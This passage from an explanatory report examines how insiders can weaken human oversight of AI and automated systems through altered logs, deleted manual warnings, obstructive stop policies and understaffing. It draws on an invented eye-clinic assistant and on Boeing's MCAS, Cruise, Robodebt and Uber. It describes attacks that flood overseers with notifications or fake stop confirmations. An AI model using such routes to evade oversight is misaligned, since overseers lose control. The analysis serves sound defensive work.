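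A match with the checkpoint proves that nobody has altered, removed or reordered the entries it covers since the outside party received the checkpoint. A mismatch shows that something changed, but the clinic needs a backup to restore the original because the hash can't. Neither result shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the software recorded "clear" while the assistant was failing, the chain will preserve that false entry.

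| What someone changed | Would the chain and checkpoint reveal it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| An entry from before the last checkpoint | Yes | A backup, to recover the original |
| An entry from after the last checkpoint | Not reliably | More frequent checkpoints |
| A reading before the software recorded it | No | An independent channel |
| Which events the software records | No | A second record of the same events |
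| What the dashboard displays | No, because the log is intact | Comparing the dashboard with the log |

The method predates today's AI systems. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta, who linked hashes to date documents, and to Schneier and Kelsey, who used the method to protect old log entries on a machine that an attacker might later take over. Crosby and Wallach made large logs quicker to check by repeatedly combining hashes in pairs until one remains. An auditor can then confirm that an entry belongs to the log without reading the others, which would suit a clinic that has to protect its patients' privacy. According to *Right to History* (2026), the proof for a log of 80 million events is only 3 kilobytes. The paper cites Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that covers billions of the certificates websites use to prove their identity, as evidence that the approach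 works at scale.

### Verifiable logs for AI agents

Much of the research from 2026 applies these methods to AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as email and databases. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a recorder that logs, for each action, what the agent proposed, which rules the software checked, whether a person approved, what ran and what changed as a result. It chains the entries together and regularly publishes a hash on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party can easily rewrite.

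The system was tested mainly on artificial workloads, along with records from a real coding agent. The full system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and publishing a hash after every 100 events cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. Such low overhead and cost give little reason to leave a log unprotected. In the tests, the system caught every attempt to edit, delete or reorder entries or to show different people different versions of the log, with no false positives. The mathematics all but guarantees this detection rate once the software works correctly, so the result is less impressive than it sounds.

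Bindschaedler and colleagues assume that an attacker takes over the machine at some point, and they promise to protect only what the recorder wrote before then. They do not guarantee that new entries are true or that every event reaches the recorder. An insider who runs the logging software is in the attacker's position from the first day, so the guarantee gives very little protection against him.

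They also think an organisation's internal audits don't need a blockchain and that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough. For the eye clinic, this would work only if the person in charge of the storage were not the administrator whose logs it protects.

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask who writes each record, to address the gap that hash chains leave. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, but Zhao and colleagues note that it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. A claim can be checked only if it names the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records needed, who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. The records can then support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable.

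In an example invented for teaching, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Three separate systems keep records: the agent, a server that issues permissions, and the gateway through which all email leaves. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm, and the gateway's log shows that the email went out, but the server has no record of a permission. If the server's log is complete, that email contradicts the claim under the firm's policy. For another email, the server's log for the relevant hour is lost, so nobody can tell whether the email had approval. An auditor with only the agent's log could have verified every hash in it and missed both problems.

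Zhao and colleagues point out that even with all three records, nobody can tell what the person who approved an email understood. Similarly, when a doctor approves the assistant's finding, the log may prove that she clicked "agree" at 10:02, but not that the data on her screen were correct or that she looked at them.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes getting the second record from the services an agent contacts. Each service signs a receipt for what it saw, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The owner can then reconstruct what the agent did without relying on the company that runs it, which might have reason to falsify its own records. The method works only if the services take part, and it covers only actions that reach them.

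The eye clinic's assistant may never contact an outside service, but its log can be checked against the archive the scanner already keeps. If the archive holds 400 scans for a given day and the log lists 388, someone has to explain why 12 are missing.

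## What happens when a system's documentation is altered?

An overseer can see what an AI system is doing from accurate monitoring data. To judge whether it should be doing that, she also needs its documentation, meaning its manuals, training materials and incident reports. In the eye clinic, the manual would explain what the assistant is for, which patients' scans it tends to misread, and what a failure looks like on the screen. It would also explain what each intervention does, such as whether rejecting a diagnosis also cancels the treatment the assistant recommended.

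Doctors could learn some of this from experience, but slowly, and patients would be harmed along the way. They can't learn the rest from live data, because a log records only what has happened, not what would happen if somebody pressed a button.

### Deleted warnings and false statements

Ditz and colleagues note that insiders could damage epistemic access by deleting or modifying key information in the documentation. As with monitoring data, a deletion does less harm if the overseer notices the gap, perhaps because page numbers skip or another page refers to a missing section. A modification replaces true information with false information, so the overseer has no reason to look for what is missing.

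Even a small deletion from a system's documentation can mislead a doctor who relies on it. Suppose a clinic's manual for an AI assistant that reads scans lists five groups of patients for whom the assistant is less reliable, and someone removes very short-sighted patients from the list. The list still looks complete, so a doctor who joins the clinic later will assume that the assistant reads these patients' scans as well as anyone else's.

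The assistant's mistakes will then look normal. Suppose 10 of the clinic's 200 patients each month are very short-sighted, and the assistant is wrong about 20% of them and 2% of everyone else. The doctors will see about six errors a month, compared with four if the error rate were 2% for everyone. Nobody is likely to worry, because even at 2%, chance alone would produce six or more errors in about one month out of five.

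The doctors would see the problem much more clearly if they looked at the very short-sighted patients separately. They could expect two errors among those ten patients, while the normal error rate would produce two or more in a group that size only about 1.6% of the time. Nobody has touched the monitoring data, and every error may still be in the log, but the deleted warning was the doctors' reason to look at that group.

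Changing the description of an intervention does a different kind of damage, because a person overseeing the system can understand a risk and still choose an action that doesn't avert it. Suppose someone rewrites the manual to say that rejecting a diagnosis also cancels the recommended treatment, when the recommendation actually stays in the patient's record. A doctor could spot a wrong diagnosis, reject it and move on, and a colleague could then act on the recommendation the next day.

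Ditz and colleagues use the term "deceptive epistemic access" for a system that appears transparent but gives inaccurate explanations of its decisions. The term would fit a false manual just as well, though they don't apply it to manuals.

### What Boeing left out about MCAS

The best-documented case of missing information about an automated system is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was automation, not AI, but the pilots' position was similar to an overseer's because they had to recognise when the system was creating a danger and step in.

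Boeing accepted a statement of facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of January 2021. According to that statement, the MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, which made its nose pitch up during a high-speed, wind-up turn. Passenger flights don't normally make this sharp corkscrew manoeuvre, but the aircraft had to handle it acceptably to win approval. MCAS corrected the problem by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

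MCAS could originally activate only in that manoeuvre, at roughly Mach 0.6 to 0.8 (60% to 80% of the speed of sound). Boeing employees described it this way in June 2015 to the Aircraft Evaluation Group, the part of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that sets minimum pilot training. Boeing later extended the range down to about Mach 0.2, so MCAS could activate at almost any speed the aircraft flew, including the low speeds around take-off and landing.

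Boeing told the FAA's airworthiness staff about this change but didn't tell the FAA's training group. The two groups had separate staff and reporting lines, and Boeing dealt with them through separate teams. The training group therefore kept relying on the old description, which was no longer correct.

Boeing wanted the training group to require no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot could complete on a tablet in a few hours, because airlines would otherwise have to put their pilots through expensive simulator sessions. The group provisionally agreed to Level B in August 2016, still believing that MCAS activated only in the high-speed turn.

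That November, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that they would have to update a description in "vol 2", and that it hadn't been a lie because nobody had told them.

A week later, the chief technical pilot proposed deleting a reference to MCAS from the training group's draft report, saying it was "outside normal operating envelope". He repeated the request in January 2017. The group had agreed to leave MCAS out based on the original description, and nobody told its staff that the description was out of date. Boeing admitted that the two pilots had deliberately withheld this information.

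The deletion spread because Boeing had to copy relevant information from the group's report into the aircraft's manuals and training materials. The report the FAA published in July 2017 did not mention MCAS, and neither did the manuals and training materials that pilots received.

### What the pilots could not know

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor, and the pilots could not regain control, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

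Pilots could see from their instruments that the nose was going down. But before the first crash, they would not have learned from their manuals that MCAS existed, that it could activate soon after take-off, or that a bad reading could trigger it. They had no description to help them connect the movement with its cause, and no instructions written for that failure.

It is less clear how far the missing information caused the crashes. *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), written by the families' lawyer, argues that if Boeing had told the FAA, pilots would have received training that prevented both. A federal court found in 2022 that Boeing's conspiracy had directly harmed the families who brought the challenge. But the crash investigations also examined the aircraft's systems, its certification and the crews' performance, according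 to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*. The training group had learned about the wider speed range before the second crash, so correcting the regulator's information was not enough to prevent it.

### The acquittal and the case against Boeing

Boeing's admissions did not settle whether the chief technical pilot was guilty. Prosecutors charged him with six counts of fraud in October 2021, and FlightGlobal reports that two were dismissed before the trial. On 23 March 2022, a jury acquitted him of the other four after less than two hours (Koenig, 2022, *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*). His lawyers said that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers hadn't told him about the changes to MCAS. One juror, quoted by *Flying*, suggested that what happened was more a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication".

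The case therefore doesn't prove that he was a malicious insider. In a 2021 agreement, Boeing admitted that two employees intended to defraud, but he was not a party to the agreement, and the jury was not convinced. The agreement also states that senior management did not facilitate the misconduct.

The case against the company lasted much longer. The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to postpone prosecution for three years if Boeing paid just over $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines. In May 2024 the department found Boeing in breach of the agreement because its programme to prevent fraud was inadequate, according to the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but in December the judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the deal.

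In May 2025 the department agreed to drop the charge in a deal that required Boeing to pay another $243.6 million fine and $444.5 million to the victims' families, and to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. O'Connor wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but he dismissed the case that November because he believed he had no authority to refuse, according to Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). An appeals court rejected the families' challenges in March 2026 and in May declined to rehear them. Boeing has no conviction over MCAS, but in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) it again accepted that the statement of facts was true and that the conduct broke the law.

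### Cruise's incomplete crash report

Incident reports are also documentation, because overseers and regulators use them to learn how a system fails. Cruise, a robotaxi company in San Francisco, admitted submitting a false report. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle, which ran over her and stopped. The vehicle did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

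The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes what the company told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration about a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. On a video call the next morning, Cruise employees gave a summary that left out the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. The written report Cruise filed that afternoon also left it out, although the rules required a description of events after the crash.

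In Cruise's version, a robotaxi stopped after a collision that a human driver had started. Cruise left out that the robotaxi then drove off with a person underneath because it couldn't detect her. An engineer or regulator who knew only Cruise's version would have no reason to investigate this separate failure.

NHTSA could discover the omission by comparing the report with the full video, which Cruise gave it the same day. Yet Cruise did not correct the report, and it left the dragging out of another one ten days after the crash. The video came from Cruise, so if Cruise had withheld it, NHTSA would have had to rely on witnesses or other recordings.

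In November 2024 the Justice Department announced that Cruise had accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation. The company agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors agreed to defer the charge for three years.

### Version histories and approvals

A version history keeps every version of a document and records who changed it, when and why. A doctor at the eye clinic could compare this year's manual with last year's, see that very short-sighted patients were no longer on the list, and ask why. The clinic could then restore the warning if necessary. Whoever runs the storage may be able to rewrite the version history, so the history needs the same protection as a tamper-evident log.

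But the doctor can't judge from a complete history alone whether a change was right. The supplier may have had a good reason to remove the warning, such as an improvement to the assistant. In Boeing's case, the emails recorded the request to delete MCAS, who made it and why. His reason had been sound for the original design, and a reader would have needed to know about the later change to see what was wrong with it.

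A document can also become false without anyone editing it. Boeing's description of MCAS was accurate when its employees briefed the training group, but became wrong when the company widened the system's speed range. A version history of the document would have shown no change. The clinic should therefore link the manual to the software, so that no update goes live until someone has checked which pages it affects.

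Requiring a second person's signed approval makes it harder for one person to alter a manual, but only if the second person knows enough to object. The FAA's training group had outdated information when it approved removing MCAS from its own report. For the clinic's manual, the approver should have seen the assistant's latest test results, and the person proposing the change should not be the only source of those results.

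Signatures can also be false. Boeing's mechanics and inspectors stamp records to confirm that they have finished each step in building an aircraft. The 2025 agreement describes hundreds of internal reports of employees breaking the stamping rules. At a factory in South Carolina, false stamps caused the company's quality systems to show required steps as complete when they weren't. The employees involved did not understand the stamping policy, and Boeing hadn't trained them effectively. An organisation that relies on approvals therefore has to check some of the underlying work.

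### Outside copies and tests

Copies held by other people protect against later changes. If the supplier and the clinic's regulator each keep a dated copy of the manual, an insider at the clinic can't change all three. Differences between copies still need investigating, because one may simply be older. If the original was false, every copy will be false too, and their agreement will make readers too confident. For example, airlines could not have discovered MCAS by comparing their 737 MAX manuals, because the manuals didn't describe it.

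Testing the system against its documentation can reveal such an error. The clinic could collect old scans with confirmed diagnoses, run them through the assistant, and compare the results for each group of patients with the manual. Suppose it tests 30 scans from very short-sighted patients and opens an investigation if the assistant gets three or more wrong. The chance of an investigation would be about 96% if the true error rate were 20%, and about 2% if it were 2%.

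Someone still has to think of testing very short-sighted patients as a group. If they make up 5% of the total, thirty scans chosen at random would include only one or two of them on average. An insider who deletes the warning from the manual may also remove the tester's reason to check these patients, so the clinic should use medical knowledge and past complaints, as well as the manual, to choose which groups to test.

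The results also have to reach the people who rely on the document. Boeing's simulator session showed that MCAS no longer matched its description, but the FAA's training group learned this only after the first crash. At the clinic, the tester should send the results to whoever maintains the manual and directly to the doctors.

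## How can a changed response policy stop an overseer from intervening?

A changed response policy can forbid an overseer to press the stop button, make her wait for permission, or send her to somebody else. She then lacks the causal power to avert the risk, even if her monitoring data is accurate, her manual is correct and the button works.

Ditz and colleagues point out that how to respond to a fault can be unclear, and that some responses work far better than others. Organisations write policies partly to choose responses in advance, so an insider who can change the policy can limit what overseers do.

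### Pseudo-options in practice

Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options, which only seem to influence the system, from options that are real but unattractive. Their example of an unattractive option is pressing a stop button for fun, which would halt a whole production line. A response policy can create either kind, and the two need different remedies.

Suppose the eye clinic's doctors have to ask the IT department to switch off the diagnostic assistant, and IT leaves these requests in a queue until its weekly meeting. The request form is a pseudo-option, because a doctor who submits it gets a receipt while the assistant goes on reading scans. Ditz and colleagues describe hackers who block an overseer's command and send back a fake confirmation, so that she believes she is in control. A receipt for an unread request can mislead an overseer in the same way without any hacking.

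Now suppose that each doctor has a stop button on her screen, but the policy forbids her to use it without the medical director's consent. Strictly speaking, she has kept her causal power, because the button still works and she could press it and accept the consequences. Some doctors would do so in an emergency, but the clinic can't count on every doctor to risk her job. To fix this policy, the clinic has to give the doctors permission to use the button, whereas the first policy can be fixed only by giving them a control that works.

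Delay can turn a real option into a pseudo-option. Sterz and colleagues mention an override available for only a split second, too short for anyone to press the button. A slow response policy has the same effect. If the assistant's treatment recommendation reaches a colleague after ten minutes and approval to withdraw it takes an hour, the doctor has the right to withdraw it but can't do so before the colleague receives it.

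### The parts of a response policy

A response policy has to settle at least five things, and a change to any of them can block an overseer.

| Part of the policy | How it can block her | What would reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | She may not act on a fault that falls below the threshold | Past faults that harmed patients but didn't count as incidents |
| Who may stop the system | The people who see the fault have no right to act on it | Shifts on which nobody present may stop the system |
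| Whose approval she needs | One absent person can prevent a stop | Requests that nobody answered |
| How much time each step may take | The stop comes after the harm | The time from request to stop, compared with how quickly harm occurs |
| What happens if nobody answers | The system keeps running | A test in which an approver deliberately doesn't reply |

It is easy to forget to specify what happens when nobody responds, because people tend to write policies for days when everyone is at work. If the policy doesn't cover this case, the system will keep running.

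### How approvals add up

Suppose a doctor needs three people's approval to stop the assistant, and she has an 80% chance of reaching each of them within an hour. If those chances are independent and everyone she reaches agrees, her chance of stopping it within the hour is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51%

With one approver it would be 80%. A second approver lowers it to 64% and a third to 51%, so each addition looks like a modest precaution, but together they leave the doctor with little better than an even chance. The number of approvers matters less than how the rule combines them:

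| Approval rule | Chance of a stop within the hour |
|---|---|
| Any one of three people | 99% |
| Any two of three | 90% |
| One named person | 80% |
| All three, asked at the same time | 51% |
| All three, each asked only after the last has agreed | 22% |

The 22% is based on the assumption that an approver who hasn't yet replied is equally likely to reply at any moment. Changing the policy to ask approvers in turn instead of all at once may take only a few words, but it would more than halve the doctor's chance.

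Approvers' availability is rarely independent. If all three attend the same Monday meeting, the doctor may reach all of them or none. If they were always available or unavailable together, her chance would be 80% whether she needed one of them or all three. Backup approvers therefore help most when they work different hours. Approvers may also refuse. If each one she reaches agrees only nine times out of ten, the 51% chance for three independently available approvers falls to about 37%.

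### When stopping is too easy

Approval rules help prevent unnecessary stops. Without them, a doctor may stop an assistant that is working properly because of a false alarm, or a resentful employee could stop it to cause trouble. The clinic's doctors could read scans without the assistant, though patients might wait longer. Suddenly stopping other systems, such as a driverless car on a motorway, can be dangerous.

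Whether a doctor should stop the system depends on how likely a fault is and how much harm each mistake would do. If letting a real fault run does 20 times as much harm as a needless stop, stopping is the better choice whenever the chance of a fault is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. If it does only twice as much harm, the chance has to be above 1 in 3. A clinic that demands near certainty before a stop is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that needless stops are the worse mistake.

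The clinic could let any one doctor stop the assistant at once and require a second person's agreement to restart it. It would record each stop with the doctor's name and reason. A malicious employee could still interrupt the service, but colleagues would soon notice if the same person kept stopping a system that was working properly. But a working assistant would also stay off when nobody could reach the second person, so the arrangement suits systems that people can do without for a while.

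### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It was automated but did not use AI. The Department of Human Services developed it in consultation with the Department of Social Services and began running it in 2015. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, made 57 recommendations.

For years, Human Services had compared tax records with the income that people reported. A mismatch was only a reason for a compliance officer to check the person's file, and officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. Robodebt removed the officer from the process. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*, the aim was to raise as many debts in a week as the department usually raised in a year.

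The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the automated system divided a person's yearly income by 26 and compared the result with what they had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department invited them to show that they hadn't under-reported. If they failed to, it demanded repayment.

Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The system would assign A$500 to every fortnight and infer that she had failed to report A$500 in each of those 13. An officer who looked at her file might have noticed that she had stopped working. Under the new process, she had to prove this herself, and failing to respond counted against her.

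The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme's income averaging did not give accurate results or comply with the Social Security Act. In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income, and in 2020 it decided to cancel all debts based wholly or partly on averaging.

#### How officials handled the legal advice

LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that Social Services had legal advice from November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission found no evidence that the department passed this advice to Human Services at the time. Social Services did raise concerns early in 2015, but the proposal a Cabinet committee approved that March mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle.

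The departments were also slow to share later legal advice. Social Services received advice from the law firm Clayton Utz in August 2018. The Royal Commission found that if Social Services had disclosed it then, Human Services should have consulted the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, sooner. Human Services did so in 2019 and learned that September that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested solely on averaging. It then took six weeks to tell Social Services, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*.

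Some public servants saw problems much earlier. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* describes an employee who emailed the head of Human Services about "a very dramatic change" in how the department assessed income and calculated debts. In July 2017 a tax official asked the department to "cease and desist" until it gave an assurance about how it was using tax data. Neither message ended the scheme, which ran for another two years after the tax official's request.

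#### What the Ombudsman heard

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog that investigates complaints about government, opened an investigation on 10 January 2017 after receiving many complaints. It asked for documents, including legal advice, according to the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023). Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017 to fix problems with how it ran.

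Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, left the 2014 advice out of the department's first response. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that she knowingly made three misleading claims in the second: that officials had revised the plan for averaging after Social Services raised concerns, that the department had therefore dropped its view that the scheme needed new legislation, and that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. An Ombudsman who believed these claims would have thought that somebody had already dealt with the legal problem.

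The Ombudsman's draft report raised questions about the scheme's legality, but the final version left them out, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). A former Human Services official admitted trying to influence the Ombudsman, and InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022) reports that senior figures at the department "effectively co-wrote" the report. Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman at the time, told the Royal Commission that he should have referred the department to a tribunal.

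That report was published in April 2017, and the scheme resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission states that the Ombudsman found the scheme consistent with legislative and policy requirements. But the Royal Commission criticised the report for "abstention from comment" and for giving the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*.

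#### What later proceedings found about individuals

In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings on the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that two, Wilson and Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, deliberately misled two Social Services officials in 2015. He told them that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew that averaging would be central to it. The Commission was not satisfied that he meant to mislead the Cabinet committee, because colleagues might by then have persuaded him that the scheme needed no new legislation.

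The commission made these findings on the balance of probabilities, and neither person has a criminal conviction over them. It decided not to refer either person to prosecutors because key admissions they had made to its investigators would be inadmissible in a criminal trial, and the remaining evidence would leave reasonable doubt.

Robodebt is strong evidence that changing a process can remove a human check from a huge number of decisions, and that people who see the fault may be unable to stop it. It is much weaker evidence about malicious insiders. The findings of dishonesty concern what two officials told other public servants and the Ombudsman. They do not establish that anyone removed compliance officers from the process to stop them from catching errors, and the wish to process far more cases adequately explains that decision.

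### Controlling changes to the policy

Ditz and colleagues list governance rules and audits among the defences against insiders. The medical director is allowed to edit the response policy, so the clinic needs a rule for how its policies are changed.

The clinic could require approval for policy changes from someone who doesn't report to the director, such as a safety officer outside her line of command. Robodebt shows why this person also needs independent information. Social Services was a separate department with its own legal advice, but Withnell told two of its officials that the averaging had been removed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended attaching any advice on the need for new legislation to a proposal before it goes to other agencies or Cabinet ministers. The clinic could likewise attach the doctors' objections to any proposed change.

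The outside approver may also have conflicts of interest. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the Robodebt referrals. Its Inspector later found that the Commissioner had declared a conflict of interest but had not sufficiently removed himself from that decision, according to the commission's *Operation Myrtleford additional information*.

Other people can test a written reason. If the director writes that a second signature will prevent needless overrides, the clinic can count needless overrides before and after the change. She may still have had another motive that isn't in the record. The Royal Commission similarly recommended that, within three months of receiving draft legal advice, the department should either have it finalised or document its reasons for not doing so. This makes it harder for officials to ignore unwelcome advice by leaving it in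 draft.

An expiry date prevents a temporary restriction from becoming permanent through lack of review. The second-signature rule might lapse after three months unless the outside approver renews it, returning the doctors' old powers. Expiry dates are a bad idea for protections, however. The Royal Commission wanted the markers on vulnerable people's files to stop expiring automatically, and staff to contact the person before removing one. The clinic should likewise put expiry dates on limits to a doctor's power to intervene, but never on the power itself.

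### Testing whether a stop order works

A policy that looks sound can still fail for a simple reason, such as an approver changing her phone number. In a stop drill, a doctor gives a real order to stop the assistant, and an observer times how long the order takes to work. The observer should keep timing until the assistant stops producing findings, because an on-screen confirmation may be wrong. The clinic can run the drill when its doctors are ready to read the scans themselves, or run it on a test copy of the assistant with the same approval process. A test copy is safer but won't show whether the real stop control works.

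Ditz and colleagues recommend regular red-teaming of oversight, in which an independent group imitates attackers to find weaknesses. They don't list insider threats among the attacks that red-teaming addresses, but a stop drill can reveal a blocked path whether the cause is an insider, an outsider or neglect.

One successful drill proves little, since even the three-approver rule works about half the time. Suppose the clinic runs 20 drills a year and investigates if 12 or fewer succeed within the hour. The clinic would have about an 84% chance of investigating if the true success rate had fallen to 51%, and about a 3% chance if it were still 80%.

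The drills have to include nights and weekends. Approvers shouldn't know when a drill is coming, or they will keep their phones at hand. In some drills, an approver should ignore the request, to test what happens when nobody answers. The person who wrote the policy shouldn't choose the dates.

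## How does understaffing weaken oversight?

An insider with authority over budgets or rotas can move people away from oversight without touching the AI system. In the eye clinic, the business director could leave posts vacant or give the doctors other work. The doctors might still have a working stop button and permission to press it, but these don't protect a patient if no doctor has time to look at his scan.

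Ditz and colleagues class understaffing as a loss of causal power and say that bringing it about takes substantial access. Most junior employees and outsiders would lack that access, but a manager who sets the budget has it as part of the job.

The team loses causal power even if each doctor on duty can still overrule the assistant on the scan in front of her, because nobody is free to overrule it on the scans still waiting. The doctors who remain also have less time for each scan, which reduces their epistemic access.

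Giving overseers more work weakens oversight in the same way as cutting their number. Ditz and colleagues describe an attacker who corrupts an AI system's training data so that the system floods overseers with trivial notifications and requests for confirmation, until they are tired enough to make mistakes. A clinic that counts only its staff would miss this increase in work, so it should also track how much work each person has.

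### A queue of flagged scans

Suppose the eye clinic belongs to a chain whose assistant flags 50 scans an hour for a doctor to check. The scans arrive at random and join one queue, and each goes to the first reviewer who is free. A review takes five minutes on average, with random variation, so one person can check 12 scans an hour. Mathematicians call this an M/M/c queue, where c is the number of reviewers. As long as the reviewers can keep up, the average wait before a review begins is:

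average wait = P ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

P is the chance that every reviewer is busy when a new scan arrives, calculated with a standard result called the Erlang C formula. With six reviewers, capacity is 72 scans an hour and P is about 33%, so the average wait is (0.33 ÷ 22) hours, or about 0.9 minutes. With five, capacity is 60 scans an hour and P is about 62%, so the average wait is (0.62 ÷ 10) hours, or about 3.7 minutes. Losing one of the six reviewers makes the average wait about four times as long.

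Four reviewers can check only 48 scans an hour, so the backlog grows by about 2 an hour. After 100 hours of work, roughly 200 scans would be waiting, and a new scan would wait more than four hours.

| Reviewers | Capacity per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | Less than a second |
| 6 | 72 | 0.9 minutes |
| 5 | 60 | 3.7 minutes |
| 4 | 48 | No limit; the backlog grows by about 2 scans an hour |
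| 3 | 36 | No limit; the backlog grows by about 14 scans an hour |

Cutting a few reviewers from a team near full capacity can therefore do more harm than cutting many from a team with spare capacity. Going from ten reviewers to six adds less than a minute to the average wait, but after going from five to four, the team never catches up with its work.

With six reviewers, each is idle about 31% of the time, which keeps the queue short when several scans arrive together. But this idle time also makes a harmful cut easy to defend, because the business director could point out that the clinic pays nearly two salaries for time spent waiting.

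Daily averages can also hide a shortage. Suppose the assistant flags 80 scans an hour during a four-hour morning and 20 an hour during a four-hour afternoon. The average is still 50, and five reviewers can check about 60 an hour, but they would fall behind by 20 an hour in the morning and have about 80 scans waiting at noon. The clinic should compare staff with workload hour by hour.

### When reviewers speed up

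In the model, reviewers keep taking five minutes per scan however long the queue gets, but real doctors would probably hurry. If the four remaining reviewers cut their average to four minutes, together they could check 60 scans an hour, and the average wait would be about 3.9 minutes, almost the same as with five people working at the old speed.

Each scan now gets a fifth less attention, and waiting times don't measure how many errors the doctors miss as a result. A manager who looked only at waiting times would conclude that the fifth reviewer had been unnecessary. To measure the missed errors, the clinic could occasionally add old scans with known wrong findings to the queue and count how many the doctors catch. It would need to do this both before and after a cut to compare the results.

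### Uber's second operator

Uber halved the number of people watching each of its self-driving cars during testing. America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, examined the decision after one of the cars killed a pedestrian. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber originally put two operators in each car. One sat in the driver's seat, watched the road and could take control, while the other sat alongside with a laptop and noted anything unusual.

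In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It had installed a tablet that simplified note-taking, and it told investigators that the change let it put more test cars on the road.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's automated driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

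The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. It identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

The NTSB did not mention the decision to remove the second operator in its statement of probable cause, but criticised it in a separate finding. It concluded that the decision gave the remaining operator more to do and took away a layer of safety. A second person might have spotted the danger, and having someone else in the car would also have reminded the driver of her duties.

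The operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone. If two people each independently looked away a third of the time, both would be looking away at once only a ninth of the time. This estimate is rough, since the second operator also had a laptop to look at and would have had to warn the driver in time. But few people would watch television while driving with a colleague beside them.

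Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, so Uber had some warning that people were not watching the road. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

Nothing in the NTSB's findings suggests sabotage. Uber wanted to test more cars, and it stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it put two operators in each car again, added a camera system that detected when the driver looked away, and limited the cars to a one-mile loop and 25 mph.

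### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The American health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. This simple code matching is automation, but not AI in the usual sense.

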